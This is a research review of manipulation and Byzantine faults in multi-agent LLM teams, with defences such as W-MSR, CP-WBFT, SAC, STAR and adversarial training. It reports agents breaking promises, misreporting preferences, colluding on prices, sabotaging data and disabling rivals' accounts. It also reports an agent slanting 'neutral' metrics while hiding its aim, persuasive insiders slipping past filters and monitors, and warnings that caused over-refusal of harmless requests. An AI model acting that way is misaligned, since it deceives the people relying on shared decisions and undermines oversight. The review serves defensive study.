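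The main reason to take the result seriously is that a filter that searches for sales talk would find nothing in these messages. But little of the bias was left by the end of a long chain, and a supplier could probably achieve more by arguing openly. The link between a cue and an idea also depends on the language model. Weckbecker and colleagues expect agents running on a different model not to share that link, so a panel of mixed models might stop the bias, though they did not test this.

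### Who has the motive

The researchers planted all these biases by telling an agent to be biased, writing its biased answer or giving it the cue. The results show how a team responds to bias, but not whether an agent would slant its contribution for its own gain.

This objection matters less for the glove supplier than it might seem. The supplier already has a motive and can write its agent's instructions, so the agent only has to follow them. Any bias planted this way comes from the supplier, whatever the agent's own tendencies.

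Models do not always obey instructions to bias a team's work, however. *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?* describes six agents, all running OpenAI's gpt-5.1-codex-mini, that worked together on a scientific study. The model refused open instructions to commit fraud, but it carried out the same kind of distortions in all six sabotage runs when a private briefing presented them as scientific standards. It apparently treated the distortions as good practice and had no stake in the result.

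The team's response depended on the saboteur's role. When the saboteur produced raw data, the other agents could compare its figures with what they expected, and in one run they submitted an incomplete study rather than use its figures. When the saboteur ran the analysis, the auditor objected to an undocumented change to the figures but accepted it once the saboteur documented it. The evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from six runs of one task with one model, but it suggests that a supplier's agent may be most successful when it presents its bias as a choice of method.

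### Negotiators with secret scores

Giving an agent a private stake, without telling it what to propose, comes closer to testing motive. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) did this with GPT-4, now an old model. Six parties negotiated over a building project with five disputed issues and 720 possible deals. Each party had secret scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. The company leading the project proposed the final deal, which passed if at least five parties, including the company and the ministry paying for the project, got their minimum.

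In the ordinary game, the researchers told every agent to compromise. In the greedy version, they told one or two agents to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. In the adversarial version, one agent would gain most if the talks failed, and its instructions suggested isolating another party. The researchers either named that party or let the agent choose.

| Agents | Successful negotiations |
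|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% |
| One greedy (a party that wants restrictions on the project) | 57% |
| One greedy (the leading company) | 27% |
| Two greedy (parties that benefit from the project) | 65% |
| One saboteur, free choice of victim | 63% |
| One saboteur, named victim | 58% |

A greedy agent did about as much damage as a saboteur, even though it was trying to reach a deal. The experiment used only 20 runs per set-up, so differences of a few points mean little, but the greedy leader's effect is too large to dismiss. Other agents sometimes accommodated the greedy agent's demands, and the final deal then favoured it. By contrast, when a saboteur chose its own victim, the other agents often ignored proposals that went against the majority.

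The greedy agents worked out which deals served them. GPT-3.5 could not do this when given the saboteur's role, so turning an incentive into suitable proposals required some ability. But the researchers had told the agents to be greedy, and following that instruction is not always in an agent's interest. For example, if the leader gets 55 points when talks fail and 60 from a typical compromise, compromising with an 81% success rate gives it about 59 points on average. If greed cuts the success rate to 27%, a successful greedy deal must bring the leader more than 70 points to beat compromising. A strategic participant would make that calculation, and the experiment does not show that the agents did.

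The ordinary game, in which every agent had instructions to compromise, gives better evidence of the effect of a private stake. The company's agent still voted more often for weak environmental protection, which gave it more points, and the environmental group's agent almost never did. Abdelnabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the agents followed their scores. The agents may also have been acting out their roles, since a language model can predict from its training what an environmental group usually wants.

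*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) separates the effects of roles and payoffs in games where self-interest leads to overuse of a shared resource. Agents with an assigned persona mostly ignored their payoffs. When the researchers removed the personas and showed the payoffs, 88.6% of outcomes with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model shifted to overuse. With either change alone, more than 99% of outcomes remained cooperative. An agent introduced as a supplier's loyal representative may therefore act on that description even when the profit figures favor a different choice.

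### Broken promises and false rankings

Negotiators can bargain hard without misreporting anything, because they can press their interests openly. Several 2026 experiments tested whether agents also say one thing and do another. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), agents announced a move publicly and then chose their actual move in private. Frontier models readily broke their promises when it benefited them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had agents write a private plan before making an announcement. In the games with the most deception, agents had already written more than 90% of their later deviations from the announcements into their plans.

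These broken promises were mostly planned, but they do not show that the agents have a stable inclination to deceive. In *When Agents Lie*, the same model broke its word in 0% of cases in one game and 98.6% in another. Some models also treated announcements as binding while others did not, so one agent may see a lie where another sees normal play. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) found similar shifts in twelve experiments with six families of models. Most models, including usually honest ones, moved towards deal-making when they received a salary or towards deception when they were anonymous.

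*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) comes closest to studying misreported preferences. Its agents ranked the places they wanted, and a fixed rule assigned each agent a place. Some rules, such as the Boston mechanism, give priority to agents who rank a place first, so an agent can gain by putting a realistic option at the top. Other rules are strategyproof, meaning that an agent can't gain by misreporting. The agents mostly told the truth under the strategyproof rules. Under the Boston mechanism, some misreported and got places they liked better, which suggests that they understood the rule when they knew everyone's preferences. Under another manipulable rule, misreporting often backfired.

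These agents were given only preferences and a description of the rule, and were not told to lie. The result therefore supports the case for strategyproof rules more directly than experiments with agents told to be biased do. However, the analysis of why agents misreported was exploratory, and an agent can also submit a false ranking because it misunderstands the rule.

### Agents with incompatible tasks

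An agent may also slant a shared result simply because that helps it finish its job. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which three copies of a Claude model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. None initially knew about the others. Over four hours, agents on every model tested assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They stopped one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and disguised some of their own code.

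No one had told the agents to sabotage a colleague, and their only private stake was an instruction to finish a task that their colleagues made impossible. A supplier's agent told to get the supplier's gloves selected would be in much the same position.

The outcome varied by model, with 120 runs for each. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others or did not end. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, although in some of these an agent first won by force and then gave way. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to decide. Anthropic found that the ability to reach a truce did not simply increase with skill at other tasks, because more capable models could also lock out their rivals faster.

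Some of the peaceful settlements were biased. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to test which programming language performed best and let the winner keep the program. In one run, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in its private reasoning it warned against being seen as "metric shopping". The other agents accepted the test, lost and gave up their tasks.

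This is the clearest example in these experiments of an agent choosing for itself how to slant a shared decision. The agent did not falsify a result, and it described its proposal as self-serving but principled. The example shows that an assigned task can lead an agent to plant bias, but Anthropic does not report how often this happened. A glove supplier's agent could slant a decision in the same way by proposing that the panel judge suppliers on delivery time alone.

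Anthropic also had three to eight agents act as competing sellers with identical costs, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and those without one matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. So even if a hospital counts on its suppliers' agents to contradict one another, they may slant their contributions in the same direction.

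### Doubting a liar and believing a lone witness

Two further tests by Anthropic examined the agents that receive biased information. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and its reports overlapped enough with the others for a careful reader to notice the lies. The agent had no warning that any source might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, accuracy stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with Anthropic's Sonnet models.

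In the other test, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts the others didn't, and together these favoured the better one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

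Making agents more sceptical might therefore protect them from a liar but also lead them to ignore a colleague who knows something important. Anthropic notes that human institutions handle this by treating sources differently. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. A hospital could do the same by requiring each agent to declare who provided it. The panel could then give a supplier's praise of its own gloves less weight than its report of a defect in them.

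## Filtering, detection and training against a persuasive insider

To stop a supplier's agent from winning over the rest of the purchasing panel, the hospital could have its agents ignore suspicious messages, try to identify the agent that sends them, or train its agents to be harder to persuade. Several of these defences come from research on networks of computers that must agree even when some are faulty.

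### Why agreement needs 3f + 1 members

Suppose a panel has a price agent, a quality agent and a supplier's agent, one of which may lie. The quality agent tells the price agent "buy". When the price agent checks with the supplier's agent, it hears that the quality agent said "reject". Either the quality agent told the two of them different things, or the supplier's agent is lying. The price agent receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot tell which agent to believe. With a fourth agent, the price agent would have another account of what the quality agent said and could go with the majority.

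The general result dates from around 1980. As Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, state it, a group of N members can reach exact agreement despite f arbitrary faults if and only if

N ≥ 3f + 1.

A group of four can therefore tolerate one Byzantine member, and a group of seven can tolerate two. Agreement here means that all honest members end with the same value, and that if they all started with the same value, they keep it.

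The result assumes that every member can message every other, messages arrive reliably, recipients know who sent them, and everyone acts in synchronised rounds. Reaching exact agreement takes at least f + 1 rounds. If some members cannot reach each other directly, the network must also stay connected after losing any 2f members. Fewer honest members are enough if everyone signs their messages, because the supplier's agent then couldn't misreport what the quality agent said.

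The theorem guarantees that a suitable procedure exists, but not that a group of language models will follow one. Classical procedures make a value permanent once a majority has accepted it, whereas language models keep revising their answers, as *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out. If three agents answer 17, 17 and 13, 17 has a majority, but any of them may change its answer after reading the others' reasoning.

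Anand and Pappas asked 15 honest agents, all running the small model Llama 3.2 3B, to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. In one set of tests, with ten runs per condition, they agreed in 60% of runs with no saboteur, 30% with two and 20% with four. Adding four saboteurs made a group of 19, which should be able to tolerate six.

Agreement also says nothing about quality. Four agents that all settle on the wrong gloves have met the theorem's standard.

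### Dropping the most extreme values

In *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) designed Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced (W-MSR), a procedure for networks in which each member sees only its neighbours' values and some members may be compromised. According to the slides *Toward Resilient Monitoring and Control of Distributed Cyber Physical Systems*, each member drops up to f of the highest values above its own and up to f of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own.

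Suppose an agent estimates that a delivery will take 10 days. Its three honest neighbours say 9, 11 and 12, and the supplier's agent says 30. With f set to 1, the agent drops 30 and 9 and averages 10, 11 and 12, which gives 11. A plain average of all five numbers would be 14.4. The filtered result stays between 10 and 11 whatever number the supplier's agent reports, but the supplier's agent could move the plain average by any amount.

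Anand and Pappas used a simpler filter that drops the f highest and f lowest values, regardless of the agent's own value. The language model then chose its next number from those that remained. When the filter dropped six values from each end, the honest agents agreed in every run, including those with no saboteur. But the saboteurs were pushing towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes values. Anand and Pappas caution that an adversary could evade it by proposing values inside the honest range.

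### Listening to confident agents

Recommendations, unlike numbers, often have no extremes for a filter to discard. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CP-WBFT, a method that filters by confidence. Each agent has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Either the agent states the score itself, or a separate classifier estimates it from the language model's internal activity. Each agent first adopts the answer of a neighbour that is more confident than it is. The system then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

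If agents state their own confidence, a single liar can change the whole group's decision. Suppose three agents recommend the cheap supplier with confidence scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the fast supplier's agent recommends its own gloves with a score of 1. All three honest agents see a more confident neighbour and switch to the fast supplier.

Zheng and colleagues report that groups of seven chose the right answer every time, even with six Byzantine members, when confidence scores came from the models' internal activity. The 3f + 1 bound still holds, because it covers the worst possible behaviour. The researchers tested only ten questions per task, chosen because strong models tended to get them right and weak models did not. Confidence is a much better guide to accuracy under those conditions than it would be against a capable liar. A supplier is also unlikely to let the hospital read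 its model's internal activity.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested CP-WBFT against agents that falsely reported a confidence of 1. Four honest agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem from a 2025 mathematics competition when working alone. After they exchanged answers with three dishonest agents, their majority answer was correct on 10% of the problems.

### Filtering by meaning

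The same paper proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which the recipient judges each message and ignores any confidence the sender claims. Each agent uses its language model to score its own answer and its neighbours' answers from 0 to 1. It drops up to f of the lowest-scoring answers, but only ones that score lower than its own. It then reads the rest and revises its answer.

For example, an agent might score its own answer 0.7 and its neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. With f set to 1, it drops only the one it scored 0.4. If every neighbour's answer scored above 0.7, it would drop none.

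With SAC, the majority answer of the GPT-5.6 Sol agents was correct on 93% of the competition problems. Agents could still learn from one another. In one network of smaller models tested on 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 43% to 60% for the weaker honest agents and from 68% to 71% for the stronger ones.

The paper acknowledges that an agent that is both wrong and overconfident may give correct answers low scores and stay wrong. Its dishonest agents were also easy opponents in that they only repeated a weaker model's answers and did not adapt their arguments to the discussion.

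### A trained insider against the filters

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested all these filters against an insider trained to choose its messages by predicting how the other agents would respond. The insider joined three honest agents, so the group was just large enough to meet the 3f + 1 bound. The honest agents ran Qwen3.5-9B and the insider ran the smaller Qwen3-4B.

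The groups faced two tasks. In a consensus game, agents started at random positions from 0 to 20 and had ten rounds to reach the same position. The group succeeded if the three honest agents ended up together, wherever the insider was. In a debate, the agents discussed 400 multiple-choice exam questions for three rounds, and the insider argued for a wrong answer chosen at random. Debate accuracy is the average share of honest agents whose final answer was right. A dash in the table marks a combination that Ju and colleagues did not test.

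| Defence | Debate accuracy, no attack | Debate accuracy, under attack | Groups that agreed, no attack | Groups that agreed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.689 | 0.254 | 0.458 | 0.140 |
| W-MSR | 0.684 | 0.461 | – | 0.233 |
| CP-WBFT | 0.679 | 0.323 | 0.715 | 0.138 |
| SAC | 0.683 | 0.368 | 0.251 | 0.137 |
| Adversarial training | 0.713 | 0.688 | – | – |

W-MSR was the best filter in the debates, but it undid only about half the damage. In the consensus game, CP-WBFT helped groups agree when there was no insider but made no difference when there was one.

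SAC lowered agreement from 46% to 25% even with no insider present. This may be because it scores answers by how reliable they seem, but no position in this game is more correct than another. The scores may therefore have led agents to ignore different neighbours arbitrarily, or to keep their current positions.

Ju and colleagues had to adapt the filters to these tasks, so the results do not test the original procedures exactly. For example, in the consensus game, a language model chose each agent's next position after W-MSR had removed extreme positions. This replaced the averaging step, so nothing kept the new position within the honest range. They also made CP-WBFT harder to cheat by calculating each agent's confidence from the probability its model gave to its answer.

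Larger groups and longer discussions did not solve the problem. With eight honest agents and 20 rounds, the insider cut agreement from 49% to 23%. Among groups of this size, 62% of those with an insider still had not agreed after 50 rounds, compared with 45% of those without one. Adding neutral agents offers less protection here than in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, where it helped teams resist stereotypes.

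The insider's position mattered more, as it did in Abedini and colleagues' experiments. In a star-shaped network of six, an insider at the centre cut agreement from 24% to 2%. With the insider at the edge and a stubborn honest agent at the centre, 88% of groups agreed, compared with 80% without an attack.

### Why plausible arguments get through

Removing outliers works on numbers because a false number does more damage the further it is from those honest agents report. But an argument does damage only if other agents believe it, and a believable argument may not stand out.

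Exam answers have no order, so Ju and colleagues' version of W-MSR dropped the dissenting reply whose answer had the least support. This stops the insider when the three honest agents agree on a different answer. But if all four agents start with different answers, each answer has one supporter, and the filter can't single out the insider's. Such splits were probably common, because an honest agent gave the same answer only 58% of the time when its first-round reply was sampled again. Once the insider has persuaded one agent, its answer has two supporters, and the filter may drop the reply of an honest agent that is still right.

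CP-WBFT has a different weakness. An agent filters out only neighbours that are less confident than it is, so an unsure agent filters out very few and is most likely to receive the insider's messages when it is easiest to persuade.

With SAC, an argument that persuades a language model may also get a good score from one. In one debate, the insider wrote that 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 12. An honest agent that had correctly answered 10 then switched to 12 and cited the insider's calculation. A calculator would have caught the error, which suggests that a hospital should check prices and dates with ordinary software rather than with another language model.

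The same problem affects monitoring. Ju and colleagues gave the transcripts to another copy of Qwen3.5-9B and asked which agent, if any, was the adversary. This monitor identified their insider in only 13% of debates, compared with 59% for the most effective earlier attack. It also wrongly flagged an agent in 20.5% of debates with no insider. A flag from this monitor would therefore be weak grounds for expelling a supplier.

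Some of the honest agents were unusually easy targets. In the debates, one of the three was instructed to be extremely suggestible, and all of them had to argue in one to three sentences. Vulnerability also varied between models. When Ju and colleagues put their insider among other models in the consensus game, it cut agreement from 96% to 21% with Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 94% to 75% with Google's smaller Gemma 3 12B, so larger models are not necessarily safer.

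### Training agents to resist persuasion

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks and trains it to respond better. Ju and colleagues ran their insider against the honest agents and recorded what each agent had read before it replied. They had the agents' model write several new replies to the same messages. A reply counted as consistent if it gave the same answer as that agent had given at the same point in a debate on the same question without an insider, and as swayed if it did not. Training on 5,652 pairs of replies made the model more likely to give the consistent answer.

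Training the agents nearly eliminated the effect of the attack. Their accuracy was 0.688 with the insider and 0.713 without it. Some resistance was likely, because they had trained on attacks by an earlier version of the same insider. More impressively, they also withstood a persuader trained by other researchers. That persuader had cut the untrained agents' accuracy to 0.428, but the trained agents scored 0.681.

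However, neither attacker had a chance to adapt. Ju and colleagues did not retrain their insider against the trained agents or any of the filters. A supplier that could keep testing its agent against the hospital's defences might find arguments that still worked, so these figures are probably closer to the hospital's best case than to what it could expect over several years.

### Do trained agents also resist good arguments?

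Stubbornness also blocks good corrections, but Ju and colleagues' training does not simply reward it. The training rewards the answer the agent gives at the same point in a debate without an insider. By then, an honest agent may already have changed its mind, and if it moved from a wrong answer to the right one, the training rewards the right one.

But the training also rewards mistakes. The untrained agents were wrong 31% of the time without an insider, so some of the consistent answers were presumably wrong too. An agent that switched from one of these wrong answers to the right one while the insider was present would count as swayed. The agents never saw an example in which the insider was right, so they may have learned to distrust anyone who disagrees confidently.

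The rise in accuracy without an insider, from 0.689 to 0.713, is reassuring, but the agents may still have become less willing to accept good corrections. Suppose discussion used to correct 10 wrong answers and spoil 10 right ones in every 100. If training reduces these numbers to 4 and 1, accuracy rises by three points, even though the agents accept fewer than half as many good corrections as before.

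It is unclear whether training made Ju and colleagues' agents better at judging arguments or just harder to persuade. A direct test would give one honest agent the right answer, or a fact that the others lack, and count how often the trained agents follow that agent. Ju and colleagues did not report such a test, but Anthropic's experiment with facts divided among four agents has a suitable design.

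### What security costs in cooperation

Earlier work shows why both sides need measuring. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. They sent one agent an instruction that would cause an accident if it spread and another agent carried it out. They then tried the warnings and planted memories that Nguyen and colleagues later used against stereotypes.

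To measure whether the defenses also made agents refuse harmless requests, the researchers separately sent unusual but harmless ones and counted how many the agents accepted. The table gives averages over five OpenAI models, all now old.

| Defence | Runs without an accident | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
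| Passive planted memory | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active planted memory | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The warnings prevented some accidents but made agents refuse many legitimate requests. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of harmless requests with no defence, 26% with the passive warning and 17% with the active one. A hospital would face these refusals every day, whereas an attack might be rare. Its agents might refuse a surprising but sensible request, such as one to delay an order until somebody had tested a batch.

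Planted memories of rejecting a harmful instruction did not reduce cooperation on average. This suggests that making agents more secure need not always make them less cooperative, perhaps because an example shows an agent more precisely what to refuse than a general warning does. But the passive memory did not protect GPT-4o mini, and about half of its runs still ended in an accident.

These results may not carry over to persuasion. The laboratory agents had to recognise a dangerous command, but a supplier's agent can promote its gloves with an ordinary argument that contains no such command. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. Their method would still be useful for testing adversarial training if sound arguments replaced the harmless requests.

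### Finding suspects and correcting their claims

The hospital could try to find the agent that is misleading the others instead of making every agent more cautious. G-Safeguard represents a discussion as a graph, with agents as points and their messages as links. A graph neural network then classifies each agent, partly by what its neighbours are doing, so that the system can cut off suspicious ones.

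*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) objects that judging a whole agent misses false claims in otherwise accurate messages and discards anything useful the agent has said. Its alternative, STAR, uses a language model to check each sentence, rate its confidence in each verdict, and correct any sentence it judges false. An agent's suspicion score is the sum of the confidence values for its sentences judged false.

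Suppose the checker finds two false sentences in a message, with confidence values of 0.9 and 0.7. The sender's score is then 1.6. If this exceeds the threshold, the other agents receive the message with corrections, and the system excludes the sender from the final vote. Because the score is a sum, a long message from an honest agent with several small errors could get a higher score than a short message containing one important lie.

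Luo and colleagues tested cooperating attackers, which could see one another's messages and either support an ally's argument or add a new one. Cooperation cut the teams' success rate by a further 5.34% in relative terms, compared with attackers acting independently. The table shows how often teams running GPT-5 nano answered correctly when the attackers cooperated.

| Defence | General knowledge | Common sense | Logic |
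|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 8% | 7% |
| G-Safeguard | 70% | 45% | 52% |
| STAR | 80% | 60% | 41% |

STAR did better on the knowledge and common-sense questions, while G-Safeguard did better on logic. An error in logic often lies in how two sentences connect, so a check of individual sentences may miss it. But the two methods were almost level on logic with Qwen-Plus, and STAR was ahead with GPT-3.5 Turbo, so this explanation is tentative.

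Both methods recovered much of the lost accuracy, but Luo and colleagues' attackers used false claims to push wrong answers. A supplier's agent that mentions only the safety tests its gloves passed makes no false claims, so its suspicion score would be zero. This is a known danger for groups of agents, as Yang and colleagues cite work in which truthful reports led a group to a false belief.

STAR also needs a checker that has access to the facts. A model that can correct every claim in a debate about an exam question could probably have answered the question itself. The method is more useful when the checker has records that the agents lack, such as the hospital's own delivery log.

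### When there is no right answer

Ju and colleagues could score their debates because every question had a right answer and their insider always argued for a wrong one. There may be no right answer when a hospital chooses between a cheap glove supplier and a fast one. A supplier's agent may also be right, since that supplier's gloves will sometimes be the best on offer. Trust scores based on questions with known answers have the same problem.

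Adversarial training does not avoid this problem, even though it needs only the answer that agents give when no insider is present. The hospital could run its panel without the supplier's agent, record the recommendation, and train its own agents to keep to it when the supplier's agent takes part. But the hospital's agents would then learn to disregard everything the supplier's agent said, including any useful information.

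A better approach would let evidence change an agent's beliefs, but not repetition or confidence alone. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems keep an explicit record of what each agent believes and why. When a message would change a belief, the system would check the evidence and its source before the change could persist or spread. It would limit or reject changes that were weakly supported and seemed to result from manipulation.

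This would help against what Li and colleagues call manufactured consensus. In their example, a seller controls several agents that bid and comment in an online auction to make an item look popular. A buyer may mistake the seller's single opinion for many independent ones. On the hospital's panel, three agents repeating the same supplier's claim would count as one source, while a test report that the hospital could verify would count as new evidence.

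Li and colleagues acknowledge that such checks could reject legitimate changes of mind and would be hard to run in large systems. A record of evidence also cannot settle how much money comfort is worth. If the hospital leaves that judgement to the panel, a supplier's agent can argue for whichever weighting favours its gloves without making any checkable claim. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the weights before the discussion starts. It may also need penalties like those for dishonest updates in federated learning, because an agent that loses nothing when a filter drops its message can try again on the next order.
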